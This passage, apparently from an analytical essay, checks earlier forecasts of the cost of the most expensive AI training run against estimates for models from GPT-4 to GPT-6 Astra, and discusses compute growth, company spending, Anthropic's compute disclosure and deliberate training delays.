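| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | None published |

Cottier and colleagues put Gemini Ultra below GPT-4 in cost, although it used more compute, because Google trained it on its own cheaper chips.

Adjusting for inflation makes little difference to this comparison. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) gives Epoch AI's costs in 2023 dollars, while Cottier's spending ceiling is in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between those years, so if his forecasts are also in 2021 dollars, $380 million becomes about $430 million in 2023 dollars.

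The definition of cost matters much more. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. That rate is within the rental range Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, but amortised hardware could cost about as much. If the $490 million is an amortised cost, it compares with $40 million for GPT-4, and record costs grew by 0.47 OOMs a year between the two models. If it is a rental cost, it compares with about $80 million for GPT-4, and growth was 0.34 OOMs a year. The first result is close to Cottier's plain extrapolation and the second to his independent impression.

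The $490 million estimate is also less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI started from what it knew about the resources used for Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed how much xAI had scaled them up.

### Scoring the starting cost

Which model was the most expensive to train as of January 2025 depends on whether unreleased models count. Among the released models in the table, it was GPT-4, and plain extrapolation came closest to its cost. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, and Epoch AI assumes that its training run took 90 to 165 days, so most of the training probably happened in 2024. Cottier's question was about what developers spend, so GPT-4.5 should count.

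The geometric midpoint of the GPT-4.5 range is about $390 million at rental prices, almost the same as Cottier's all-things-considered figure. If the amortised cost was half the rental cost, as it was on average in the 2024 paper, the midpoint is about $195 million, which almost matches his independent impression. Both matches make sense, because Cottier set his all-things-considered figure above his independent impression partly to account for other people's use of cloud prices. They are also partly luck, because the range is so wide.

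The whole GPT-4.5 range lies inside Cottier's 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, but this is a weak test because the interval is so wide. Cotra's $1 billion is near the top of the GPT-4.5 range, so it was probably too high. Plain extrapolation was too low by a factor of at least two at rental prices, mostly because its starting point was too low.

### Scoring the projections for December 2026

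Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had the highest compute estimate of any model in Epoch AI's database. One can estimate its cost roughly in several ways:

- At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would have cost about $920 million.
- If a dollar bought 1.49x more computing each year, as Epoch AI's chip sales data suggest, the cost falls to about $580 million.
- The improvement may have been larger. According to Epoch AI, price-performance roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which OpenAI used for Astra. A full doubling since Grok 4 gives about $460 million.
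- Counting chips gives more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. LifeArchitect.ai's page *GPT 6* estimates that pretraining lasted from about January to July 2026. Six months on 100,000 chips is about 440 million chip-hours, which would cost $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion at $2 to $3 an hour.

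The last estimate doesn't fit the compute figure well. If all the chips had run for six months, each would have done only about as many operations per second as the older chips used to train Grok 4. Either the training run used fewer chip-hours, or Astra's true compute was higher than 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

These estimates range from about $460 million to $1.3 billion. All three of Cottier's projections for December 2026 are inside that range, and Cotra's $1.9 billion is above it. If the estimates are rental costs and amortised costs are half as large, the range becomes $230 million to $650 million. Cottier's plain extrapolation is still inside that range, but both of his best guesses are above it. So it is not yet clear which of his three projections is the most accurate.

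### Why a right level can hide a wrong rate

A forecast of cost combines a starting cost and a growth rate, and errors in the two can cancel. On a logarithmic scale,

error in forecast = error in starting cost + error in growth rate × years

Suppose the actual record cost was $100 million at the start of 2025 and has grown by 0.5 OOMs a year since then. It would now be about $920 million, matching the prediction of Cottier's all-things-considered view, even though his starting cost would be almost four times too high and his growth rate less than half the true one. If both growth rates continued, the true cost at the start of 2030 would be about $32 billion, more than eight times his forecast.

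Cottier's three forecasts make it especially hard to infer the growth rate from costs, because all three reach about $1.4 billion around October 2027. The plain extrapolation starts lowest and grows fastest, while the all-things-considered view starts highest and grows slowest. Costs will therefore become less and less useful for distinguishing the forecasts until late 2027, even though the forecast growth rates differ by a factor of almost two and a half.

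A better test measures growth directly, from two observed costs. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of e on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the growth rate is

√2 × e / years between the runs

If each cost is typically off by a factor of two, e is 0.3. A growth rate estimated from two years of data then has a typical error of 0.21 OOMs a year, which is too large to distinguish a rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take more than eight years of data.

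### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Compute estimates have errors too, but they avoid the problem of rental and amortised prices. Astra used about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out three and a half years later, so record compute grew about 3.0x a year. If it had grown 5x a year, the rate Epoch AI measures for frontier language models, Astra would have used 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly six times its estimated compute.

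| From | To | Growth in compute a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | 3.5x |
| Gemini Ultra | GPT-4.5 | 5.4x |
| GPT-4.5 | Grok 4 | 1.9x |
| Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.7x |
| GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | 3.0x |

Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI fits its 5x-a-year trend to the top five models at each date since 2020, while the table follows only the leader. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, record compute grew about 4.4x a year, also slower than the fitted trend. Compute for the top five can grow faster than the record for a while if the models behind the leader are catching up, as they seem to have done since GPT-3.

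The rest comes mostly from the 14 months after Grok 4. Record compute grew 4.0x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, but those slow months brought the average down to 3.0x. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing, and quotes Josh You's view that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI changed course in summer 2025 with GPT-5, which used about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute.

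OpenAI had found reinforcement learning a better use of its money than more pretraining. GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3, but o3 had much more reinforcement learning and scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that scaling up the later stages of training further would have taken more time than market pressure allowed. It predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale those stages, and OpenAI did return to them with Astra.

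Missing data could also explain some of the gap. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, so a larger run than Astra may already exist without a public estimate.

Subtracting 0.17 OOMs a year for better price-performance from compute growth of 0.48 gives cost growth of about 0.31, or 2x a year. This is close to Cottier's independent impression of 0.3, but the result depends on the last model included, and ending at Grok 4 gives 0.43. The estimate could also rise again soon. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for its next models, according to PC Gamer. If a model trained with four times Astra's compute came out in March 2027, cost growth since GPT-4 would be 0.40.

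### What Anthropic disclosed

Compute estimates for individual models became less certain in December 2026. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, and that outsiders generally overestimate their compute. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so the final runs of most of these models probably cost less than that.

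McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, which is why AI companies usually keep training compute secret. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as speed, prices and known hardware. Vladimir Nesov had done this for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure he revised his estimate in a comment on backslashN's post. He now considers a scenario with a quarter of the pretraining compute he had estimated before, but half the hardware. The hardware falls by less because the new scenario assumes 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and these need more hardware for each operation. An error in FLOP therefore doesn't always lead to an equally large error in dollars.

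Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not affect the growth rate, but outsiders' errors may have grown as developers published less and found more efficient methods. If the estimate for GPT-4 was right and the one for Astra was twice the true figure, record compute grew 2.5x a year rather than 3.0x.

There is no direct evidence that the Astra estimate is too high. The seven models with the highest compute estimates come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so correcting the Claude estimates wouldn't change the record. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a discount that suits Claude may be too large for OpenAI's models.

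The disclosure also doesn't give the compute used in Anthropic's largest runs. Nesov tries a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one version of Fable, among the company's biggest models, which would cost about $300 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The compute of these largest runs matters more for forecasting the most expensive run than the compute of a typical Claude model.

### Total spending and the cost of one run

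Most Claude models needed training runs costing under $100 million, but Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown much larger. You estimates that it rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $100 million run would be about 1% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic's spending has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, both much faster than the cost of the most expensive training run has grown since GPT-4.

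The two are related by a chain of shares:

cost of largest run = total compute spending × share for research × share of research for final runs × share of final runs for the largest one

Any of the three shares can change. The research share falls when a company gains customers, because it needs more chips to serve them. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research and $2.7 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*. The second share falls when researchers run more experiments, and the third falls when a company trains several models instead of one very large one.

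OpenAI is the clearest example, because it made both GPT-4 and Astra. If its spending grew by 0.48 OOMs a year (3x) while the cost of its record run grew by 0.31 OOMs a year, the share of spending that went to the record run shrank by about a third each year. In 2025, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, while its new flagship, GPT-5, used much less training compute than GPT-4.5.

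A forecaster who used company budgets to measure training costs would therefore have overestimated their growth, but looking only at final runs would have hidden how much more companies could spend on them. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. A developer that could use all of it for a single run could match Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about a week. A 100-day run there would use about 7 × 10^27 FLOP and cost about $7 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

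So the record could jump without any new construction, which is a reason to doubt that the slow growth since Grok 4 is the start of Cottier's long-run slowdown. Financing also seems unlikely to prevent larger runs in the near term.

Chip supply is more relevant to the long run. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49x yearly improvement in performance per dollar gives growth in chip spending of about 1.7x a year, or 0.23 OOMs, which is close to Cottier's 0.2. The cost of the largest run can't grow faster than this once the run takes a constant share of all chip spending, but today's record run uses a tiny part of the world's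 chips, so its share can still rise.

### Deliberate delays

In 2026 some developers began to slow their training deliberately. The *GPT 6* page records a pause in Astra's reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Nesov guesses this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be a record.

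Delays this short hardly change a growth rate measured over years. If Astra had come out six weeks later with the same compute, record compute would have grown by 0.47 OOMs a year since GPT-4 instead of 0.48. A delay can even make the next run more expensive if the developer uses the time to bring more chips online.

Longer delays may follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Nobody knows how long that would take. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, so the cost of a complete training run might keep rising.

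A regression on past costs could not have predicted any of this, because developers had never agreed to such limits before. Cottier's arguments for a slowdown were economic, and they don't cover a company that can afford a larger run but chooses to wait. A forecaster who takes such agreements seriously should add them as a separate scenario with its own probability and extend the interval downward.

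### What nearly four years can show

The evidence since January 2023 is strong enough to reject some forecasts. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year from Cottier's $3.3 million estimate for Minerva would have put the record at about $23 million by September 2026. Even the lowest rental-based estimate for Astra is 20 times that. Cottier avoided this underestimate by using a much higher starting cost for 2025, which assumed very fast growth until then.

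He was probably also right that growth would exceed 0.3 OOMs a year over some period of two to five years. Costs grew by about 0.52 OOMs a year over the three years from Minerva, at his corrected figure of $13 million, to Grok 4, at $490 million. If Grok 4's amortised cost was half as much, growth was still about 0.42 OOMs a year.

Cottier's long-run rate of 0.2 OOMs a year is much harder to test, because it is an average up to the arrival of transformative AI. Suppose costs have grown by 0.4 OOMs a year since the start of 2025 and will grow by 0.15 OOMs a year from now on. If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2028, the average from 2025 will be 0.31, and Cottier's rate will have been clearly too low. If it arrives at the start of 2040, the average will be 0.18, and his rate will have been slightly too high.

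More accurate cost figures would help more than a few extra years of rough estimates. If developers published what their runs cost to within about 10%, two years of data would measure growth over those years with a typical error of 0.03 OOMs a year, compared with 0.21 for estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of two. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its computing, and it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. If other developers did the same, outsiders could see whether the cost of the record run grew slowly in a given year because overall spending had slowed or because the money had gone to experiments and serving customers.
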